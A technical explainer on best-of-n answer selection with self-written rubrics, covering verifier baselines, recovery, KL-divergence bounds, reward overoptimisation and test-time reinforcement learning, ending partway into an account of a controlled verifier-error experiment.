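# Best-of-n selection with model-written rubrics, and when a verifier does no better than a random draw

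## How best-of-n selection with a rubric works

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same request n times, a scorer rates each answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a program that runs tests, a model trained for scoring, or a general-purpose language model that writes a list of criteria for the request, called a *rubric*, and then scores each answer against it. The same model can write the answers, write the rubric and do the scoring.

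The model that produces the answers is the *generator*, and each answer is a *candidate*. Whatever scores or picks among the candidates is the *verifier*, even when it is the same model as the generator. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) explains that generation determines which answers are available and verification determines which one is returned. The verifier therefore can't return anything better than the best candidate. The procedure is a case of *test-time reward selection* because the score only changes which outputs reach the user, not the model's weights.

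### The loop, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle and wants the answer in under 120 words.

The generator answers several times at a non-zero *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs produce essentially the same answer and leave nothing to choose between. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) draws 8 candidate answers to questions about long videos at temperature 0.8. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 attempted fixes for each software bug at temperature 1.0.

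Raising the temperature further adds variety but can lower quality. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, sampled 64 answers per prompt from a model with 3 billion parameters. On a typical open-ended prompt, almost all 64 meant the same thing. A higher temperature reduced quality by more than the added variety improved it, for a net loss of 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

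Next the verifier writes the rubric. A *self-written rubric* is written by the same model that answers or judges, usually from the request alone, before the model reads any candidate. For the kettle request, it might have five yes-or-no criteria: the answer names an acid that dissolves limescale, gives the amount, gives the soaking time, says to rinse afterwards, and stays under 120 words. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria atomic. Coarser rubrics grade whole dimensions such as clarity, or give a single overall mark. Rubrics in actual use are longer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each labelled by importance.

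Then comes the marking. For criterion i, write s_i = 1 if the candidate meets it and 0 if not, and let w_i be the criterion's weight. Raghavendra and colleagues use weights of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) and 3 (must have). The candidate's score is the share of the available weight that it earns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

All candidates for one request face the same rubric, so the denominator doesn't affect which of them wins. It only puts scores for different requests on a common scale. The verifier can judge one criterion per call or the whole list in a single call, and *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit for such checklists, supports both. With four candidates and five criteria, the first method takes twenty calls and the second takes four. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that judging all criteria together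 made the verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the full rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This removes the sum, but it leaves no record of which criteria produced the score.

Finally, the program returns the candidate with the highest score. If two or more tie for the highest score, it usually picks one of them at random or takes the one generated first. For independent samples, both rules perform equally well on average, because the order of generation is unrelated to quality.

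At no step does anything compare a candidate with a known right answer. The rubric stands in for one.

### One at a time, in pairs, or all in one list

The loop above is *pointwise*, meaning the verifier scores one candidate at a time. In *pairwise* judging, the verifier compares two candidates and picks the better one. In *listwise* judging, it gets the whole set at once and either picks a winner or ranks the candidates. The three methods differ considerably in how many verifier calls they need.

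| Candidates | Pointwise, whole rubric per call | Pairwise, every pair once | Pairwise, every pair in both orders | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 1 |

Pointwise judging suits rubrics because each yes/no question concerns a single answer. However, grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A short checklist also has few possible totals, so close candidates easily get the same score.

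Comparing candidates directly avoids that problem, but it takes more calls and some bookkeeping. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the judge may answer "no preference", since both candidates may be equally right or equally wrong. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour an item for its place in the prompt, and a coin toss decides if the two verdicts conflict. The verdicts must then be combined to pick one winner, which can be difficult because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The simplest remedy is to count wins. Designers also skip some pairs to reduce the number of calls. *Mid-Harness* (2026), on agents that work in a command-line terminal, caps its default tournament at six pairs.

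Listwise judging uses the least compute and gives the judge the most to compare. With GPT-4o as the judge, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports better accuracy from asking for the ranked list directly than from asking for pairwise preferences first, though the direct list was also the most affected by presentation order. Candidates can also be judged in small groups. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) scores a pool of 128 candidates in groups of four and finds less systematic error than when the model scores them one at a time.

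A rubric can be used in any of these formats. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge two answers and one criterion, and collects a pass or fail for each answer plus a preference between them. The preference is worth a quarter of a point, so two answers that both pass can still get different scores.

### What to measure a verifier against

A verifier's percentage of good picks means little by itself, because if the generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that picks at random will also be right 90% of the time. Three reference points help interpret the percentage.

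The lowest is the *random draw*, which returns one candidate chosen uniformly. Its expected quality equals that of a single sample, whatever n is. Let μ be the expected quality of one answer from the generator at the chosen settings, and q_i the quality of candidate i. All n candidates come from the same distribution, so each has expectation μ, and the random draw has expectation

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E[q_i] = \frac{1}{n}\cdot n\mu = \mu$$

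For questions with a right answer, μ is the single-sample accuracy, called *pass@1*. Zhang and colleagues saw the equality in practice: the average score of the pool stayed close to the score of one direct response as they went from 4 samples to 40. A verifier that only matches the random draw therefore wastes all the computation it uses. In the kettle example, with a separate call for each criterion, it takes 25 calls (four answers, one rubric and twenty verdicts) to get what one call would have given.

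A random draw at the chosen settings may be too weak a baseline, because a system that doesn't select would often answer at a lower temperature than one that does. The first large study of verifiers, on school maths, used temperature 0 for a single guess and 0.7 for a hundred, because those values worked best for each. If the low-temperature answer is better than the random draw, a verifier must beat that answer too to improve on a system that doesn't select.

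*Majority vote*, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the candidates. It needs no verifier, only a way to decide whether two candidates agree, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but awkward for prose. Ahmed and Elafifi group answers by meaning and return the most central member of the largest group; Raghavendra and colleagues return the software patch most similar to the other fifteen. Where a vote is possible, it is a harder baseline for a verifier to beat than a random draw, and a fairer one, because voting takes little extra computation once the n samples have been generated.

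*Oracle selection* always returns the best candidate, so it sets the upper limit for any verifier. On right-or-wrong questions, it succeeds whenever at least one candidate is right. It requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it is useful only for measurement. When all candidates are right or all are wrong, the oracle and a random draw give equally correct results. A verifier can therefore affect correctness only on *mixed prompts*, which have at least one right and one wrong candidate. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) scores its verifier only on these prompts.

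*Recovery* places a verifier between the bottom and the top. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines it as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E[q_{\text{verifier}}] - E[q_{\text{random}}]}{E[q_{\text{oracle}}] - E[q_{\text{random}}]}$$

where each expectation runs over all the requests in the test. Zero means no better than chance and 100% means the best candidate every time. The figure can be negative, when the verifier prefers the worse answers.

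Raghavendra and colleagues report that, with Qwen3-Coder as the generator, a random draw fixed 39.6% of the bugs, the most-similar patch 47.6%, the top scorer on the rubric 54.2%, and the oracle 65.6%. The rubric therefore recovered 14.6 of the 26.0 points between a random draw and the oracle, or 56%, while the similarity rule recovered 31%. The rubric did well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics after exploring the code and GPT-5 did the marking, so the result doesn't show how well a model can mark its own work.

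### A worked example

Suppose the earlier kettle example has four candidates and weights all five criteria equally. The true qualities are assumed values, similar to those a careful expert might assign.

| Candidate | Criteria it misses | Criteria met | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rinsing | 4 | 0.6 |
| B | amount, rinsing | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | word limit | 4 | 0.9 |
| D | amount, soaking time, rinsing | 2 | 0.4 |

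A random draw has expected quality (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4)/4 = 0.60. The oracle picks C, which has quality 0.90. A and C tie for the top rubric score with four points each, so choosing between them at random gives an expected quality of (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. The rubric therefore recovers (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 50% of the oracle's gain over a random draw.

Every verdict was correct, and the two weakest answers scored lowest. The problem was that forgetting to rinse acid out of a kettle and running a few words over the limit each lost one point. Weights could fix this. If the acid and the rinsing are worth 3 points each, the amount and the soaking time 2 each, and the word limit 1, then C scores 10 of 11 and A only 8, so C wins outright and recovery is 100%. But the same model writes both the weights and the criteria. If it had made the word limit worth 3 points and the rinsing 1, A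 would have won with 10 of 11. The user would then get an answer of quality 0.6, the same as the average random draw, and recovery would be zero.

A tie across the whole set has the same effect. In Landesberg's illustration, four candidates have qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives them all the same top score. The expected quality of the selected answer is then the average, about 0.74, well below the best candidate's 0.90.

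### History

Ranking a model's samples predates the use of rubrics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI gave the method its familiar form. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained a separate verifier on the labels. At test time, they used the verifier to rank 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the highest-ranked one. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

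In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that a general chat model could judge open-ended answers from instructions alone. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics with access to reference answers, then used the rubrics as rewards for training. Raghavendra and colleagues later used model-written rubrics to choose among finished outputs.

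Each of these verifiers relied on outside information. Cobbe's learned from an answer key, Gunjal's rubrics drew on reference answers, and Raghavendra's rubrics came from a second model that had read the code. A model that writes its rubric from the request alone and then grades its own candidates has only what it already knew when it answered. The argument for using it anyway is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, though this may not hold for a given model and task. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same request, so a verifier that can only tell easy requests from hard ones doesn't help. The evidence has to show whether the verifier can tell good answers from bad ones within a single request often enough to beat a random draw.

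## What selection by score shares with reward optimisation

Most of what researchers know about optimising language models against a score comes from training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the generator's weights so that its answers score higher. Best-of-n selection can use the same score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as using the reward model as a reranker instead of a training objective. Both methods make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and for best-of-n a short calculation shows by how much.

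### The distribution of selected answers

Let π(y) be the probability that the generator produces answer y to a given request, and r(y) the verifier's score for it. Let F(r(y)) be the share of the generator's samples that score below y. Suppose that scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur. The program returns y when one of the n candidates is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so

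$$\pi_n(y) = n\,F(r(y))^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y)$$

With four candidates, an answer at the 90th percentile of the scores becomes 2.9 times as likely as it was before selection (4 × 0.9³). The median answer becomes half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile becomes 250 times less likely. Answers above the 63rd percentile become more likely and those below it less likely; with 16 candidates, this threshold rises to the 83rd percentile. No answer can become more than n times as likely. Doubling every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only an answer's rank.

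The ideal result of RLHF has a similar form, proportional to π(y) exp(r(y)/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat best-of-n and RLHF as members of one family, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that rises with its score. They also train a model on the best and worst answers from each set of n, so that a single sample from it resembles a best-of-n pick. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximate formula for the β that corresponds to a given n.

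Now suppose the scores are pure noise, unrelated to the answers. Then every answer is equally likely to land at any percentile u between 0 and 1, and its average multiplier is

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,du = 1$$

The selected distribution is therefore the original one, and best-of-n is a random draw, just as it is when all the candidates tie.

Selection can also change the output a great deal without improving it, because a verifier can be perfectly consistent about something irrelevant. If it always gives the highest score to the answer with the most commas, and commas have nothing to do with quality, the selected answers will have more commas, but their expected quality will stay at the single-sample average.

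### How far selection can move the output

The usual measure of that movement is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For best-of-n it is the average, over the answers that selection returns, of the logarithm of the multiplier. Among those answers the percentile u has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which gives ln u an average of −1/n. So

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

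This comes to 0.64 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. Selection therefore makes the answers it returns 1.9 times as likely, on geometric average, with four candidates and 6.3 times as likely with sixteen.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, by returning it every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They found the same problem with a real model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model has few plausible answers and the formula is already too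 high at around 20 candidates.

A rubric runs into this limit for a different reason. Ten yes/no items of equal weight allow only eleven totals, from 0 to 10. If ties for the top total are broken at random, selection can change the probability of each total, but answers with the same total keep the relative probabilities they had under the generator. If the generator reaches the highest total with probability p, the divergence can't exceed ln(1/p), however many candidates it draws. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses the coarsest case, a verifier that only accepts or rejects. If it accepts a share s of all answers, selection multiplies the probability of an accepted answer by (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s, which is never more than 1/s.

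The amount of selection pressure a rubric loses depends on how its total scores are distributed. The table compares the divergence, in nats, for two invented cases with the bound.

| Candidates | Continuous scores (the bound) | Eleven totals, all equally common | 50% of answers score 10, 30% score 9, 20% score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.38 | 0.69 |

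Having only eleven possible totals barely weakens selection at n = 4 if answers use the whole range. Selection suffers more when the rubric is so easy for a capable generator that half its answers get full marks. Adding more candidates then barely helps. Unequal weights help a little, because they allow more distinct totals. Weak selection pressure also limits the damage from a wrong rubric, because the rubric can't change the output much.

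In theory, best-of-n works well when the score is right. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected answer beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4. Gui and colleagues show that, with continuous scores, no other way of reweighting the generator's answers improves that win rate by as much as one percentage point at the same divergence. Both results use the same score to select the answer and to decide whether it wins, so they don't show what happens when the score is only a proxy for quality.

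### Optimising a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the classic experiment on that question, run at OpenAI. Human labels on the necessary scale would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. Smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of those labels. A generator then produced n answers, and the gold model scored the one that a proxy had scored highest.

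As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, even while the proxy's own score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve that fitted best-of-n was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over an unselected answer, α is the initial rate of gain, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it (this β is unrelated to the one in RLHF). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Selection there is no better than a random draw, and beyond that point it is worse. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

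On their scale, 4 candidates correspond to d = 0.80, 16 to 1.35 and 60,000 to about 3.2. The small loop is therefore early on the curve, although the position of the peak depends on the proxy. Larger proxies and those trained on more data did better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and selecting with them gained little at any n.

Random error alone wouldn't explain the decline. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting by score partly selects for noise, but expected quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must be worst among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length well after it stops helping. A rubric criterion such as "covers the topic thoroughly"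 could fail in the same way.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They wanted to know how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), so each further improvement needs many times more data. Their theory assumes normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and limits the gain to

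$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the divergence and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit reflects how far selection moves the output, the second how much the scorer has learned. For n = 4 the first limit is 1.13σ, close to the 1.03σ that a perfect scorer would in fact gain. The second doesn't carry over directly to a self-written rubric, which draws on whatever the model learned in training and not on a countable set of comparisons. The general point does carry over, though. Once the scorer's information runs out, more candidates don't buy any more quality.

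### When more samples hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned the rise and fall into a theorem. Let ε² be the verifier's mean squared error over the generator's answers, and suppose scores lie between 0 and R_max. Compare best-of-n with some better way of answering, and let C, the *coverage*, be the average factor by which that better way makes its own answers likelier than the generator does. C is small if the generator already produces good answers fairly often. Up to a constant, and once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the better way by at most

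$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

As n grows, a set of n answers is more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain a bad one that looks good. If one answer in a thousand is terrible but gets the top score, such an answer appears in 0.4% of sets of four and 63% of sets of a thousand.

Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow with √n, so that second term isn't just a weakness of the proof. They also show that even the best choice of n can leave an error on the order of ε^(2/3), while the theoretical limit for any method is on the order of ε. Ignoring constants, when ε = 0.01 the error would be about 0.046 instead of 0.01.

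InferenceTimePessimism is an alternative to best-of-n that doesn't automatically return the top scorer. It uses the candidates' scores r to find a cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) is 1. That quantity is each candidate's weight, and β here controls how cautious the method is. The program then goes through the candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. A candidate below the cut-off has no chance, and above it the chance rises only in proportion to the amount by which its score exceeds the cut-off, so a single unusually high score doesn't decide the outcome.

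For any fixed β, the loss is guaranteed to stay below a fixed bound however large n becomes. With the right β, that bound matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. But the right β depends on C and ε, which users normally don't know, and the guarantee doesn't imply that the method beats a well-tuned best-of-n on a particular task.

In experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini as generator and 8,192 candidates per question, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models ended 5.6% below the generator's own accuracy on school maths, while InferenceTimePessimism ended 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism gained 12.4%. The serious harm thus needed both a poor verifier and thousands of candidates, so it is a weak argument against choosing among four or sixteen.

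Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error because multiplying all the scores by ten changes it without changing which answers are chosen. They instead measure how often the verifier puts two sampled answers to the same request in the wrong order. Scoring two answers as tied when they really differ counts as half an error, as does scoring them differently when they are really tied. This measures *within-prompt discrimination*, which the small loop depends on. If this error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n is optimal for win rate. At large n it can still favour bad answers with inflated scores, so they offer a variant whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. They also warn that a low ordering error doesn't ensure high average quality, because even a few mistakes may greatly reduce it.

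### From choosing to learning

Best-of-n selection discards the scores after choosing an answer, whereas *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) uses them to update the generator's weights on the requests it is answering, without an answer key. In its basic form, the model answers each question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority answer. A common update rule, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. As in best-of-n, only differences among answers to the same request matter, so a verifier that gives them all the same score provides no training signal.

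A majority vote rarely works for open-ended requests, so *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with rubrics the model writes itself. Three copies of one model act as answerer, rubric writer and judge, and only the answerer's weights change. For each prompt, the answerer produces a group of responses and the judge scores them. The program then stores a good, a middling and a bad response with clearly separated scores. From time to time, the rubric writer reads the stored responses and proposes new criteria that would explain the differences between them. The program keeps a criterion if its verdicts vary across the stored responses and favour the better ones, and deletes any that ranks near the bottom three rounds in a row. The remaining criteria supply the reward for the next update, and the updated answerer's responses then lead to new criteria.

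Ties were a problem here too, because yes/no verdicts left too little difference between responses. Wang and colleagues therefore score each item by the probability, between 0 and 1, that the judge assigns to "pass" rather than "fail". The same change would give a ten-item rubric in the small loop nearly continuous totals, so selection would apply most of the pressure that the bound allows.

Across two Qwen models, SERPO raised scores by up to 20.6 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by up to 20.3 on ResearchQA. The average over six benchmarks, four of them outside the training prompts, rose by up to 8.1 points. Much of the procedure is circular, since the model's own rubric determines which responses count as good, and the procedure then keeps the criteria that agree with that judgement. But the final scores came from a grader that took no part in training, so the rubrics must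 have carried some information about quality. We can't infer from these gains how much the rubrics would help with a single choice, because training ran for 30 passes over the prompts, and a slight tendency to prefer better answers can add up over that many updates.

Errors also build up over repeated updates. *TRUER* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a question with 32 sampled answers, of which 18 share the same mistake, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. Majority voting rewards the 18. The update makes that mistake more common, so it wins the next vote more easily, and the right answer becomes steadily harder to recover.

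The proposed remedy is a separate verifier, the *rectifier*, trained on a limited set of solved problems with extra weight on common wrong answers and uncommon right ones. Its parameters then stay fixed. During test-time training, it checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that one, the runner-up. If neither passes, no answer receives a reward. In all nine combinations of model, task and rectifier, single-sample accuracy ended higher than with rewards based on the majority answer.

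The same rectifier can also select among finished answers. Shen and colleagues had it score 32 answers per question, grouped the equivalent ones, and returned the answer whose group had the most support from the scores. This beat majority vote in all six configurations they tried, by 0.17 to 6.67 percentage points, though they chose the scoring rule by testing it on the target questions, which probably inflates the gains. The comparison with the untrained rectifier is more relevant to the small loop. On one fixed set of answers, training raised the accuracy of the rectifier's judgments from 72% to 87% and cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%. A model that grades its own answers with a rubric it wrote has had no such training, so it is closer to the untrained rectifier.

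### Where the likeness ends

Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged, so if the verifier scores a bad answer highest, the generator is no more likely to write that answer again. Training on the selected answers can compound the error. Suppose a developer trains a model to copy best-of-4 perfectly, then applies best-of-4 to the new model. Each of the four candidates is already equivalent to the best of four, so the winner is equivalent to the best of sixteen. After ten such rounds, the model's answers are equivalent to the best of more than a million samples from the original model, and the bound on its divergence from that model has risen from 0.64 nats after the first round to 12.9. A flaw in the scorer that almost never shows up among four candidates may then dominate the output.

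In the loop, the generator also doesn't adapt to the score, so its candidates are the ones it would have written anyway, unless someone puts the rubric in its prompt. Under training, every update favours whatever earned the reward, which may include phrasing that sways the judge. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n, and that it needed far more KL divergence both to raise that score and to lower it. A divergence that lowers the gold score under one method may therefore be harmless under the other, so the peak of one method's curve can't be used to decide when to stop the other.

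The loop doesn't explore, either. An answer that the generator would write once in a million tries will practically never be among sixteen candidates, however good the verifier is. Training can in principle make such an answer common and then build on it, but it is less clear whether this happens in practice. In some of Shen and colleagues' runs, accuracy on a single sample rose while the share of questions with at least one right answer among 32 samples barely changed. They suggest that training in those runs mostly made the model more reliable at producing what it could already produce sometimes. Selection does the same without changing the weights.

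## When the arithmetic gives no gain over a random draw

Whether selection beats a random draw depends on how often the candidates include both right and wrong answers, and how often the verifier picks a right one when they do.

### Two candidates

Suppose the generator answers a request correctly with probability p, independently each time. Two candidates are then both right with probability p², both wrong with probability (1 − p)², and mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). If q is the share of mixed pairs in which the verifier picks the right answer, then

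$$\text{accuracy} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$$

A random draw has accuracy p. Subtracting it leaves

$$\text{gain} = 2p(1-p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With p = 0.6, 48% of pairs are mixed. A verifier that picks the correct answer in 60% of those pairs (q = 0.6) raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, a gain of 4.8 points. At q = 0.5 the gain is zero, and at q = 0.4 the verifier loses 4.8 points. An oracle has q = 1 and gains 24 points, so a verifier recovers a fraction 2q − 1 of the oracle's gain, or 20% at q = 0.6.

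In these formulas, p belongs to a single request. The gain over a set of requests is the average of their individual gains, which is usually smaller than the gain calculated from the average p. If half the requests have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3, the average p is still 0.6, but only 30% of pairs are mixed, so a verifier with q = 0.6 gains 3.0 points instead of 4.8. If the generator always gets the same 60% of requests right and the other 40% wrong, no verifier can gain anything.

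Real generators are partly like this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) looks at 128 competition maths problems on which the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Differences in difficulty can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose a verifier gives a high score to every answer to the easy requests in the earlier example (p = 0.9) and a low score to every answer to the hard ones (p = 0.3). If we draw one right and one wrong answer from the whole set and break ties with a coin toss, the right one ranks higher 81% of the time. But two answers to the same request always tie, so q is 0.5 and the gain is zero. Iyengar measured this inflation for a language model that scores attempted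 software fixes. The model ranked a right fix above a wrong one 79% of the time across all bugs, but 75% of the time when both fixes were for the same bug. Only the 75% figure is relevant to selection, though the difference is small in this case.

### What makes a verifier weak

People call a verifier weak if it is smaller than the generator, solves fewer of the problems itself, or judges answers badly. Only the quality of its judgements appears in the formula.

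A verifier's size is at most a rough guide to q. A program that runs a good set of tests has no parameters, yet its q may be close to 1. Solving a problem and checking an answer are also different abilities. For example, it is much easier to multiply two numbers than to find the factors of their product. A strong solver can be a poor verifier of its own work, because whatever led it to write a wrong step may also lead it to accept that step when it marks the answer. *Selecting or Solving?* gives evidence that solving and selecting differ in practice too, since the weakest of its five verifiers gained the most from seeing the candidates.

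q isn't a fixed property of the verifier, either. A stronger generator gets the easy requests right every time, so they drop out of the mixed set. The requests that remain are harder, and their wrong answers are probably more plausible. A judge that did well on some other model's answers could therefore have a q near 0.5 on these. For a self-written rubric, the number to know is q on the model's own mixed prompts, and it takes a fair number of labelled prompts to tell 0.55 from 0.5.

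### Verifiers that accept or reject

Many verifiers only pass or fail an answer. Let t be the *true-accept rate*, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the *false-accept rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Given one right and one wrong candidate, it accepts only the right one with probability t(1 − f) and only the wrong one with probability f(1 − t). In all other cases it treats them alike and a coin toss decides. Adding these up gives

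$$q = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

So a verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.6 has q = 0.6 and gains the same 4.8 points as before. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses an identity of this form to compare two selectors on the same pairs. The difference in their accuracy equals half the share of mixed pairs times the difference in how well they discriminate.

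With more candidates, suppose the program returns a random one of those the verifier accepts, and counts it as a failure if the verifier accepts none. Write a = tp for the chance that a candidate is right and accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar shows that the probability of success is

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

The part in the large brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right, called the *precision*, and it doesn't depend on n. It is therefore the ceiling:

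$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one answer passes, but it doesn't raise the chance that a passing answer is right. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, so the ceiling exceeds p only if t exceeds f. With p = 0.6, the odds start at 1.5. If the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones (t = 0.8, f = 0.6), the odds rise to 2, which is a ceiling of 66.7%. If it accepts 70% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones (t = 0.7, f = 0.8), the odds fall to 1.31, which is a ceiling of 56.8%, below the 60% accuracy of a random draw.

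The gain with two candidates depends on the difference t − f, while the ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, so one verifier can have a larger gain but a lower ceiling than another. In the table, p is 0.6 throughout, and the program returns one of the two candidates at random if the verifier rejects both.

| Verifier | t | f | q | Accuracy with two candidates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
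| Strict | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 64.3% | 93.8% |
| Uninformative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Misleading | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 57.6% | 56.8% |

The lenient and strict verifiers perform almost the same with two candidates, but with more candidates the lenient one can never exceed 67%, while the strict one can reach almost 94%. The strict verifier accepts only 12.8% of answers, so it takes about eight attempts on average to find one that passes.

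An uninformative verifier does worse than a random draw if the program returns nothing when the verifier rejects every candidate, and this counts as a failure. With t = f = 0.5 and p = 0.6, accuracy is 30% with one candidate, 45% with two and 56% with four, and it slowly approaches 60% as more are added. Even the lenient verifier, which does carry information, lowers accuracy from 60% to 48% when there is only one candidate.

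Iyengar found the same effect in real data on software bugs. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of them in a single attempt. Discarding any attempt that a language model scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to fall back on. The loop in this reference avoids the problem by always returning the top-scoring attempt, however low its score, but a rubric with a pass mark would still have it. Returning nothing can still be the right policy if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure that harm.

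### The same verifier with errors added

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) ran a controlled test of this arithmetic. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school-maths questions. An exact checker accepted or rejected each answer, and Hou flipped a fixed share of its verdicts at random.

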